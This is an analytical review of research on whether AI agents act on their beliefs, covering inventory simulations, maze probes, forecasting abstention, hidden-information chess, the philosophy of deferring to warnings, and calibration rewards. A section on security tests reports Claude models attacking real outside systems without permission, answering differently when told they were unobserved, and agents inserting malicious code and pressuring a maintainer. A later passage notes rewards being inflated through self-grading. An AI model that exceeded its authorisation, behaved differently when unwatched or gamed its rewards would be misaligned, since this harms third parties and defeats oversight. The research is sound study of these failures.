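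Unlike the button game, most jobs have no formula for the right choice, and a poor result could come from bad inference or bad decisions. Deb and Krishnan (2026) try to separate the two in *STOCKTAKE*. Their agent spends 26 simulated weeks ordering stock for an electronics importer. Six conditions, including port congestion and the state of a shipping canal, change from week to week, and the agent must infer them from unreliable reports. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must write down its reasons every week before ordering.

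Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. One tops up to a fixed stock level and ignores all signs of trouble. The other sees the same reports as the agent, updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and picks the action that is cheapest on average across about 200 simulated futures. If these programs cost B and O, and the agent costs A, then

skill = (B − A) / (B − O)

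In one run, B was $9,101, O was $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. It spent $562 less than B, and the gap between B and O was $2,169, so its skill was about 0.26. An agent with negative skill would have saved money by ignoring the reports.

| Model | Problems it named | Average delay | Skill | Weeks with a named problem in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 26% |
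| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began, but the models' costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek were the quickest to notice and still did worse than the program that ignores trouble. Their low shortage rates are misleading, because an agent can avoid shortages by overspending. Shortage rates also partly reflect how severe the problems were. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice.

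The agents' written reasons show that they sometimes did too little about a disruption and sometimes too much. During a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left but ordered nothing, explaining that it already had 104 units on the way. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but then locked in its freight rates for four. It also flew in stock and ordered 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and had 117 in transit.

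Deb and Krishnan's conclusion that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know may be too strong. Claude's decision followed from its written reasoning, which overestimated how soon the stock would arrive. A model can also name a problem without knowing how long it will last. The Bayesian program knew the true probability that each problem would start or end, whereas the models had only a description in words. A model that expected the canal to stay closed for two months would overspend even if it acted perfectly on that expectation.

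### Splitting regret in two

STOCKTAKE relies on what agents write about their beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity instead. In the study, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a maze. At each step the model saw the whole maze as text and chose to go left, right, up or down.

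Probes estimated the probability of each position in the maze, of holding the key, and of the door being open. Okcu and colleagues combined these estimates into a single belief about the model's situation. To estimate what the model wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. They assumed that the model is more likely to make a move if it leads to a situation the model values more:

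P(move) = exp(value of where it leads) / (sum of the same term over all four moves)

They then chose the values that best fitted the model's actual moves. With a belief and a set of values, one can calculate how much a move loses. Suppose the probes put the model in cell A with 60% probability and in cell B with 40%, and only two moves are worth considering:

| | Value if in A (60%) | Value if in B (40%) | Average |
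|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Left | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Best move for each cell | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

If the model goes left, its expected regret is 9.2 − 5.6 = 3.6, compared with an agent that knows where it is. Given the model's belief, the best action is to go up, which yields 6.0 on average. Going left instead loses 0.4, which is the belief–action gap. The remaining 3.2 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning its position before moving.

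Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 moves. To see the effect of reasoning, they compared the model's usual moves with those it made when they forced it to choose immediately.

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

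Entropy measures how spread out the belief is, so the model's beliefs had become vaguer after reasoning, even though it seemed to act more consistently with them. The two changes are compatible because an agent with no idea which cell it was in could still have a belief–action gap of zero if going up were best in both A and B.

Both changes could also come from how they were measured. The model could see its position on the map, so it had little reason to become less sure of it. The probes read the end of the prompt before reasoning and the end of the reasoning afterwards, and the model's position may be harder to decode from the end of the reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model about its surroundings, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move, and stayed about 83% accurate.

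The fall in the gap from 0.467 to 0.268 is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values before reasoning and another after it. On moves left out of the fitting, the first set predicted 29.2% correctly and the second 45.2%. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. If the inferred values are wrong, a move that suits the model's real preferences can look like a mistake, so part of the fall may reflect better estimates of the model's values.

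A simpler experiment gives firmer evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning about a maze at many points, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about its current situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did an answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were right both before and after, so the model could describe the maze correctly while switching to a worse move. In three other cases, it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. It may not have considered the wall when choosing.

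### Questions that nobody can answer

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve models whether various share prices would be higher ten trading days later, which no one could know in advance. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. When they saw only the question, they gave a probability 6.5% of the time. Adding two past prices raised this to 14.8%, and adding a full panel of technical indicators used by traders raised it to 54.0%. When the panel was for a different asset, the rate was 3.5%.

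However, any probability counted as an answer, including 50%. If an answer has to be at least 15 points away from 50%, the figure with the full panel is only 7.5%. On average, the stated probabilities were 4.7 points from 50% without data and 7.7 with the panel. A forecast of 53% gives the client almost the same information as declining to answer. If the outcome is a coin flip, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.2509, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The prompt set no penalty for a wrong answer either, so giving a probability didn't break the threshold rule. The rise to 54.0% shows that the panel made models much more likely to offer a forecast, but it is little evidence of how often those forecasts were confident.

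The forecasts were still bad. Their Brier score was 0.281, and events the models gave a 55% to 65% chance happened only 35% of the time. But there were only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another on 90% of their calls, so the poor results may partly reflect a period in which prices happened to move against the recent trend.

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced the panel's real figures with plausible false ones. Models gave a probability on 24.5% of questions when they saw only a few figures, 37.6% when they saw the full real panel, and 36.8% when every number in the panel was false. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which gave a probability on 1.4% of questions with a few figures and 40.3% with either panel. Most of the other models answered nearly always or never, whatever they saw.

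Aggarwal infers that models answer because the panel looks authoritative, not because of the information in it. But the models had no way to detect the false figures, so even an ideal forecaster would have treated the two panels alike. The experiment shows that the figures needn't be true to have their effect, but it doesn't show whether the models were responding to how the panel looked or to what they thought the figures meant.

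When Aggarwal told the models to decide whether a question was knowable before choosing what to do, forecasts with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered them only to 47.6%. Models told to judge knowability first called the question unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. With or without a panel, they gave a forecast on only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unpredictable.

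Aggarwal takes this to show that models have the right judgment but don't use it when they act. They may instead form the judgment only when asked. Either way, the result is evidence against akrasia, because an akratic model would label a question unpredictable and forecast anyway, and these models almost never did.

### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model learned to decline unpredictable questions and answer the others. Afterwards it gave no forecasts on the 40 share questions, even with the full panel, but still answered every question the panel could settle.

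Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to refuse questions about the future. He asked it about predictable future events, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and about hidden present facts, such as the number showing on a covered die. The model declined all the questions about hidden facts and none of those about future events.

The training worked less well when the required format left no room for reasoning. The model often asked for a web search instead of declining, although no search could reveal the outcome. Across seven trained versions, the model was right on only 57% of the answerable questions it answered, though its stated confidence averaged 84%. The training examples used only 90% for yes and 10% for no, so it never learned to express moderate confidence. One version trained on slightly fewer cases gave a forecast on all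 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather. Training can therefore improve what a model does while making its stated confidence less accurate, and the improvement may disappear when the format changes.

### Confident captures in hidden-information chess

Acting consistently on a wrong belief can make things worse. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

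Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability above 50% of being royal. If it had been calibrated, at least 31 of them should have been royal, but only one was. Its actions matched its stated confidence, since it took the pieces it said were probably royal, but that confidence was too high. Joshi found no method that reliably beat guessing at where the royal piece was once the opponent could have moved the royal status, so the model should seldom have been so sure.

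Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues had already found it badly calibrated on ordinary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in 4 of 8 such captures and GPT-5 mini in 2 of 14. These samples are too small to compare the models reliably.

A follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), suggests that the result also depended on how Joshi asked. It compares the model's Brier scores with those from giving every enemy piece the same probability. In new games with the original set-up, the model scored 0.053 worse. With a rebuilt set-up on the same day, it scored only 0.010 worse, which could be chance. The rebuilt set-up asked for the move and the probabilities separately and let the model reason first, among other changes, so it is unclear which change mattered. With this set-up, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6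 all did slightly better than equal probabilities.

These newer models also usually acted on their beliefs. In 232 positions, they could capture the royal piece and had given that piece at least a 50% probability of being royal. They captured it and won in 204 of those positions (88%). In the other 28, they passed up an immediate win they had rated as likely, but the probability and the move came from separate requests, so the models may not have been using that probability when they moved.

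### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from that year in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

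In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this claim in the September assessment, conceding that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm.

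The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth differ in what the models wrote before acting.

- Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Several times it remarked that its next step would work either way.
- An internal research model doubted the simulation enough to test it, wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet, and continued. It stopped when it realised that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the incident.
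- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this.

The research model's main mistake was about its surroundings. Opus 4.7 was right about its surroundings but didn't check whether it had permission. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. When separate copies of the model were shown individual results from the incident without the rest of the history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident was biased. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

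A mistaken belief can't fully explain this, because even a sincere belief that the systems were probably simulated wouldn't have justified the attack. Suppose harming a real system is 100 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. By the threshold rule, the model should continue only if it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, sure the system is simulated. A model that continues until it has proof to the contrary is using a far lower threshold. Like the models that answered quiz questions regardless of the penalty, it gives too little weight to the consequences of being wrong.

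The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, though its tests deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises, with no known harm (report quoted in Willison, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

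When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the earlier incident, the model sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have real consequences. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In the reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it acknowledged possible harm, so the conflict is partly about conduct. This is closer to practical akrasia than anything in the maze or the stockroom, but a model can acknowledge a risk without judging that it should stop.

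Anthropic also recreated the scenario as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real system.

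## Whether the conclusion or the self-assessment should give way

Developers could give an agent a veto that withdraws any conclusion the agent itself judges unjustified. Agolli argues that such a veto can make the agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even if its self-assessment is usually right.

A ban on akrasia doesn't justify the veto by itself, because an agent can also end the conflict by giving up its self-assessment. Of the three positions on Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, only the defeat view requires her to give up her conclusion. The best defence of the veto doesn't depend on settling that dispute, but on which policy works best over many cases.

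### The case for deferring to a warning

This defence comes from Lasonen-Aarnio, one of the level-splitters. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, she imagines Lobelia, who passes the time in a mountain hut by working through real forensic cases. Lobelia correctly concludes that Penelope committed one of the crimes. Then a friend who is an expert in expedition medicine tells Lobelia that she has hypoxia and that her reasoning is probably flawed. The friend is mistaken, because people don't normally get hypoxia at that altitude, but Lobelia doesn't know this.

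As with the stubborn pilot, Lasonen-Aarnio allows that Lobelia may keep her knowledge but criticises her disposition, meaning how she tends to respond across a range of cases, because Lobelia would have kept the belief even if her friend had been right.

Dropping beliefs only when the warning is accurate would be better, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this isn't humanly feasible. She compares the problem to climbing, where people learn to check their knots and harnesses every time, although checking only after a mistake would be more efficient. A climber who needs the check has already failed to notice the mistake, often because of the same tiredness or altitude that caused it.

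That leaves two policies, keeping the belief whatever the expert says or suspending judgment whenever such a warning arrives. Suspending judgment scores 0. Ignoring the extra value that knowledge may have over a merely true belief, the other policy scores:

(share of true beliefs × value of a true belief) − (share of false beliefs × cost of a false belief)

Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true one is good, so suspending judgment is better than keeping the beliefs if at least half of them are false. If nine out of ten such expert warnings are right, and flawed reasoning seldom reaches the truth, well over half of the beliefs will be false. A weaker warning can change the result. Suppose Lobelia learns only that she had a 10% chance of hypoxia, and that her belief would be false only if she was hypoxic. Keeping the belief is then better unless a false belief is more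 than nine times as bad as a true one is good.

In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio applies the same reasoning to akrasia. A lifeguard who believes someone is drowning but stays in her chair shows a bad disposition, even if she was watching an illusion, because she can't be disposed to ignore only the false alarms. Similarly, a person who keeps a belief she judges irrational would ignore that judgment just as readily if it were correct.

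Agolli accepts that deferring is the best policy for an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. But the defence of the veto needs a stronger premise than the one about human beings, because an agent that could tell the warnings apart even imperfectly might do better than one that always deferred.

### A thousand warned conclusions

In the earlier example, an agent correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit a software function, then receives a misleading warning from a critic with an excellent record. Agolli describes an agent that has an internal signal of sound reasoning but can't use it in its self-assessment. The signal affects which conclusions the agent keeps, but the self-assessment has no access to the signal or to any record of how well the agent chooses what to keep. Reasoning is "sound" here if the agent responded competently to the information it had,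 even if that information was misleading.

Suppose the critic warns against 1,000 of the agent's conclusions and is right about 900 of them. Keeping a conclusion that rests on sound reasoning earns 1 point, keeping any other conclusion loses 1 point, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. The signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
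|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, the agent should defer. With it, deferring forgoes 50 points, so the policy defence of the veto fails for this agent.

So far the self-assessment has been based only on the critic's record. Agolli next adds information that the agent doesn't use when deciding what to keep, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. A conclusion passes the self-assessment if it is more likely than not to be sound, given the information the self-assessment uses.

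| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent keeps it? | Self-assessment approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The check is favourable for 60 conclusions, of which 40 are sound, so the self-assessment approves all 60. It rejects the other 940, of which 880 are unsound, so it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. Applying the veto removes all 101 and cuts the score from 50 to 37.

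The self-assessment is reliable overall but wrong in most of the cases where the agent resists it. This is because the agent keeps a rejected conclusion only when the signal is present, which is usually when the reasoning was sound. Among the conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, the agent keeps 57 of the 60 sound ones but only 44 of the 880 unsound ones. Agolli also uses these figures to answer the comparison with the lifeguard, arguing that the agent isn't ignoring its self-assessment indiscriminately.

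The rejections are still useful, because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that both sides accept. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, with reports scored the same way as kept conclusions, and can run a check that always detects bad reasoning but deducts 0.2 points each time. Checking the disputed conclusions raises their reporting score from 13 to 36.8, while checking the accepted ones lowers theirs from 37 to 30.2. The best plan is therefore to check only the disputed ones, which gives a combined score of 123.8 for keeping and reporting, compared with 100 if the agent reports everything unchecked.

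However, the agent doesn't need to be akratic to get most of this benefit. It could suspend judgment on a disputed conclusion until the check was finished, and lose only the 13 points it would have earned by relying on the 101 conclusions in the meantime. Agolli notes that the agent could also give up its negative judgment but keep a flag that sends the conclusion for checking. This scores as well as the akratic plan.

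### Why the conflict doesn't show which side is wrong

In Agolli's contrasting example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent has no other evidence. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rejects the conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The conflict is the same as in the software case, but here the agent should drop the conclusion.

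The same problem can arise over many cases. Two agents might each have 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are sound. Each agent keeps 140 conclusions, although its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. They differ only in that the skilled agent's 140 include 95 sound conclusions and the careless agent's include 45.

| | Skilled agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a veto | +50 | −50 |
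| Score with a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments without an echo | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments with an echo | 950 | 850 |

An echo, the reverse of a veto, makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps. The veto helps the careless agent and harms the skilled one, while the echo does the opposite. A designer who knew only how often each agent disagreed with its self-assessment and how reliable the critic was couldn't tell which change each agent needed.

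Developers might instead reward an agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. But the agent could earn this reward either by letting its self-assessments overrule its conclusions or by making them repeat its conclusions. A self-assessment that always repeats the conclusion adds no information, so there is no reason to have one. Agreement can also fall when an agent improves. If the auditor's self-assessment had originally missed the problem with the identifiers, learning to notice it would create a new conflict.

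Nobody has trained a model specifically for this kind of agreement, but Agolli cites experiments in which similar methods failed. Models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose but accuracy did not. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. Outside information may not be enough if the same model interprets it. Tests of a business agent in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) suggest that a model judges its own work worse than an independent observer does, even with external checks.

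### Comparative Authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle called Comparative Authority. Under this principle, when an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion. The agent should have to withdraw it only if there is evidence that letting the self-assessment force withdrawals makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that guides what the agent keeps should also be able to correct the self-assessment, without making the self-assessment merely repeat the agent's decisions.

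For the software agent, this would mean inspecting the disputed inference, since running the same analysis again might only repeat a mistake. Developers should also let the self-assessment use the signal. It would then reflect the fact that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions are sound, and they would meet its own standard. This would end the conflict without losing any of the 57. Adding a record of how often the agent had been right to keep conclusions would have the same effect. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, because the record would come from comparing the agent's choices with the facts, whereas Aisha only compared her answers with themselves.

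The self-assessment should keep its own checks so that it can still flag a wrong signal. Even when the agent is right to keep its conclusion, a warning may be a good reason to mark the finding as contested or to delay an irreversible action.

The principle puts the burden of proof on the veto, which is hard to accept for an agent whose signal nobody has tested. If that signal is useless and the critic is right nine times in ten, keeping all 1,000 conclusions loses 800 points. Checking them wouldn't justify the policy, because at 0.2 points each the checks would use 200 points and save only 100 sound conclusions. Until researchers have tested how well an agent chooses what to keep, a critic's good record is a reason to defer.

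### How much depends on the numbers

Agolli chose the numbers to show that a veto can do harm, and says so. Small changes can reverse the result. If an unsound conclusion costs λ points instead of 1, following the signal beats dropping everything only when

(signal rate for sound conclusions) / (signal rate for unsound ones) > λ × (number unsound / number sound)

The left side is 95/5, or 19, and the right side is 9λ, so the signal stops being worth following when λ exceeds about 2.1. At λ = 1, it stops being worth following if the critic is right more than 95% of the time.

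The case against the veto is even more sensitive to λ, because it depends only on the disputed conclusions. Keeping them scores 57 − 44λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 1.3. Lasonen-Aarnio's assumption that false beliefs do more harm than true ones do good could by itself justify the veto. At λ = 10, the penalty in the Treaty of Tordesillas example, the veto would raise the agent's score from −355 to 28. An agent that adjusted to the stakes would already have dropped most of the disputed conclusions, but many of the models in the abstention experiments hardly adjusted.

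Agolli also proves a result that doesn't depend on these figures. If the signal contains any information about soundness that the self-assessment lacks, then for some value of λ, relying on the self-assessment alone would discard conclusions worth keeping. That value may be far from the one that applies to a given job.

The imagined signal also separates sound conclusions from unsound ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. The best comparable figure Agolli cites is 0.85, for a probe that detected wrong answers on one set of questions. A signal present for 85% of sound conclusions and 15% of unsound ones would have an AUROC of 0.85. It would keep 85 sound and 135 unsound conclusions and score −50, which is worse than deferring. A signal with more than two levels might still identify a few conclusions worth keeping, if the agent acted only on the highest level.

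### Whether the signal is just more evidence

Someone who holds the defeat view can accept all the arithmetic and still deny that it supports akrasia. On this view, the critic's warning is higher-order evidence against the conclusion and the signal is higher-order evidence for it, so an agent that has both should weigh them together. If the signal is strong enough, the agent is justified in keeping its conclusion. The mistake is then in its self-assessment, which leaves out some of the evidence.

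Agolli largely concedes this. If the signal represents whether an inference's steps succeeded, and the agent revises the inference when they fail, there is reason to count the signal as part of the agent's evidence. The defeat theorist can then criticise both the self-assessment and the veto. If the signal is a reliable mechanism rather than evidence, the agent may be irrational to keep its conclusion, although a veto would still lower its score. The example is therefore a better argument about how to design agents than about whether akrasia can be rational.

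Calling the disputed conclusions justified beliefs raises another problem, because only 57 of the 101 (about 56%) are sound. Most people wouldn't say that someone is justified in simply believing a claim that is 56% likely to be true, so rejecting the conclusions, as the self-assessment does, may be right even after taking the signal into account. Agolli acknowledges in a note that 56% may be enough for a sensible guess but not for outright belief.

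Lowering one's confidence, as defeat theorists usually advise, works well here. If sound conclusions are true and unsound ones false, as in the example, being certain of all 101 disputed conclusions gives a Brier score of about 0.44 (lower is better). A self-assessment based on the check alone would put the probability of each conclusion at about 6%, which scores 0.50. Confidence of 56% in each scores 0.25 and involves no conflict, provided that the agent can use the signal and the check together.

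### Looking for a signal of sound reasoning

Agolli says that no study has yet measured the kind of signal the argument requires. The known signals predict whether an answer is right, but a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, or a wrong one by reasoning well from misleading information. A signal of correctness might be just as useful to a user who wants only correct answers. But the critic's warning is about the agent's reasoning, so evidence that the answer is right doesn't directly address that warning.

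*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt so far. It gave models solutions to mathematics problems with valid answers but flawed reasoning. For example, some solutions left out an essential step, and others had their steps in random order. Each of the nine leading models tested could solve at least 94.7% of the problems, but their success at recognising flawed solutions ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5.

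Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b. The probe was about 89% accurate at separating sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. It could have been detecting either soundness or the model's verdict, because the two always matched in these cases. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. A probe trained with examples of such solutions did little better than chance on them.

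This is discouraging for the argument, which depends on a signal that stays informative when the self-assessment is wrong. But it isn't a direct test, because the models graded solutions someone else had supplied, and no critic had warned them. The models also erred by accepting bad reasoning, whereas the veto causes harm when a model rejects good reasoning in its self-assessment.

The apparent signal may also depend on the answer. In four models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activity for a valid answer with the activity for a wrong one, without changing the reasoning in the solution. This reversed more than half of the mistaken approvals in each model.

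### Four proposed experiments

Agolli's first experiment would look for the signal among conclusions that a critic has warned against. It needs true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false ones reached by good reasoning, so that researchers can separate the soundness of the reasoning from the correctness of the conclusion. The warnings should vary independently in whether they are right, how good the critic's record is, and how forcefully the critic expresses them.

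Such cases are hard to collect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions that leading models wrote for difficult physics questions. Only 24 combined a right answer with a mistake in the reasoning, and none combined a wrong answer with flawless reasoning. Even experts may disagree about which reasoning is sound. A review by physicists and another by language models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake. When both found one, they named the same step only 51.4% of the time.

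Researchers would also have to measure the signal among just the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, because a signal can do well across all the warned conclusions and still do harm among the rejected ones. Suppose the signal in the worked example were present for 8% of unsound conclusions instead of 5%. Following it would still score 95 − 72 = 23 overall, which beats deferring. But among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, the agent would keep 57 sound and about 70 unsound ones, so letting the self-assessment veto them would raise the score.

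The second experiment in the double dissociation test would change the signal inside the model and check whether the model keeps different conclusions. Finding a signal doesn't guarantee that changing it will have a useful effect. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying a series of steps and backtracking when it got stuck. By the end of its reasoning, probes could predict whether its answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But pushing the model's internal activity in the directions associated with correct reasoning didn't consistently improve its reasoning. Agolli's test might still succeed, because it measures only whether the model would keep or drop a conclusion.

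The third experiment would compare a veto, training for agreement, and sharing the signal with the self-assessment while preserving its own checks. It would use a fixed set of investigations that the models hadn't seen in training, and compare each method with a similar one that didn't encourage agreement. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents drop sound conclusions more often after misleading warnings, and that sharing the signal will reduce conflict without making agents worse at choosing what to keep. The effect of training for agreement should depend on which side it changes.

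The fourth experiment would test whether training had changed a model's self-assessment or only what it reports. A model might learn to answer yes whenever it is asked whether its conclusion is justified, but still be able to find the faulty step when asked to look for one.

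## What alignment should require

Agolli proposes letting an agent's self-assessment use the signal that guides its conclusions, which would repair one kind of mismatch. Developers also have to decide what to require of a model's confidence in general. The five main candidate requirements each need their own test.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence matches accuracy | Check whether about 70% of the answers given at 70% are right, including on subjects the model didn't train on |
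| Stated confidence matches internal confidence | Ask the same question twenty times, and compare how often the answer recurs with how sure the model sounds |
| Acts follow confidence and stakes | Change only the penalty for a mistake, and see which answers the model withholds |
| Doubt triggers checking before irreversible acts | Set the same doubtful task in a version the agent can undo and one it can't, and compare how often it checks |
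| The self-assessment can disagree with the conclusion | Plant mistakes in the agent's reasoning, and count how many its self-assessment catches |

### What developers ask of their own models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists calibration among the kinds of honesty it covers. Under the constitution, Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

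The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that an assistant that acts as well as answers should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. The assistant should also control side effects and express uncertainty to limit the harm from mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

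None of these instructions specifies how sure an assistant should be before it acts, or how to tell whether its expressions of uncertainty are accurate. Researchers have tried to turn such aims into something a model can learn.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a charge for inaccurate confidence. Their model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence q. It then earns

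reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, about 0.43 by stating 95% and 0.45 by stating 50%.

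A model that states the true probability p earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some similar rewards lack this property. If the model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Deliberately wrong answers can also win under the full reward if the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0.

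Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but the researchers had removed some of the relevant ones, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
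| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model judging the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

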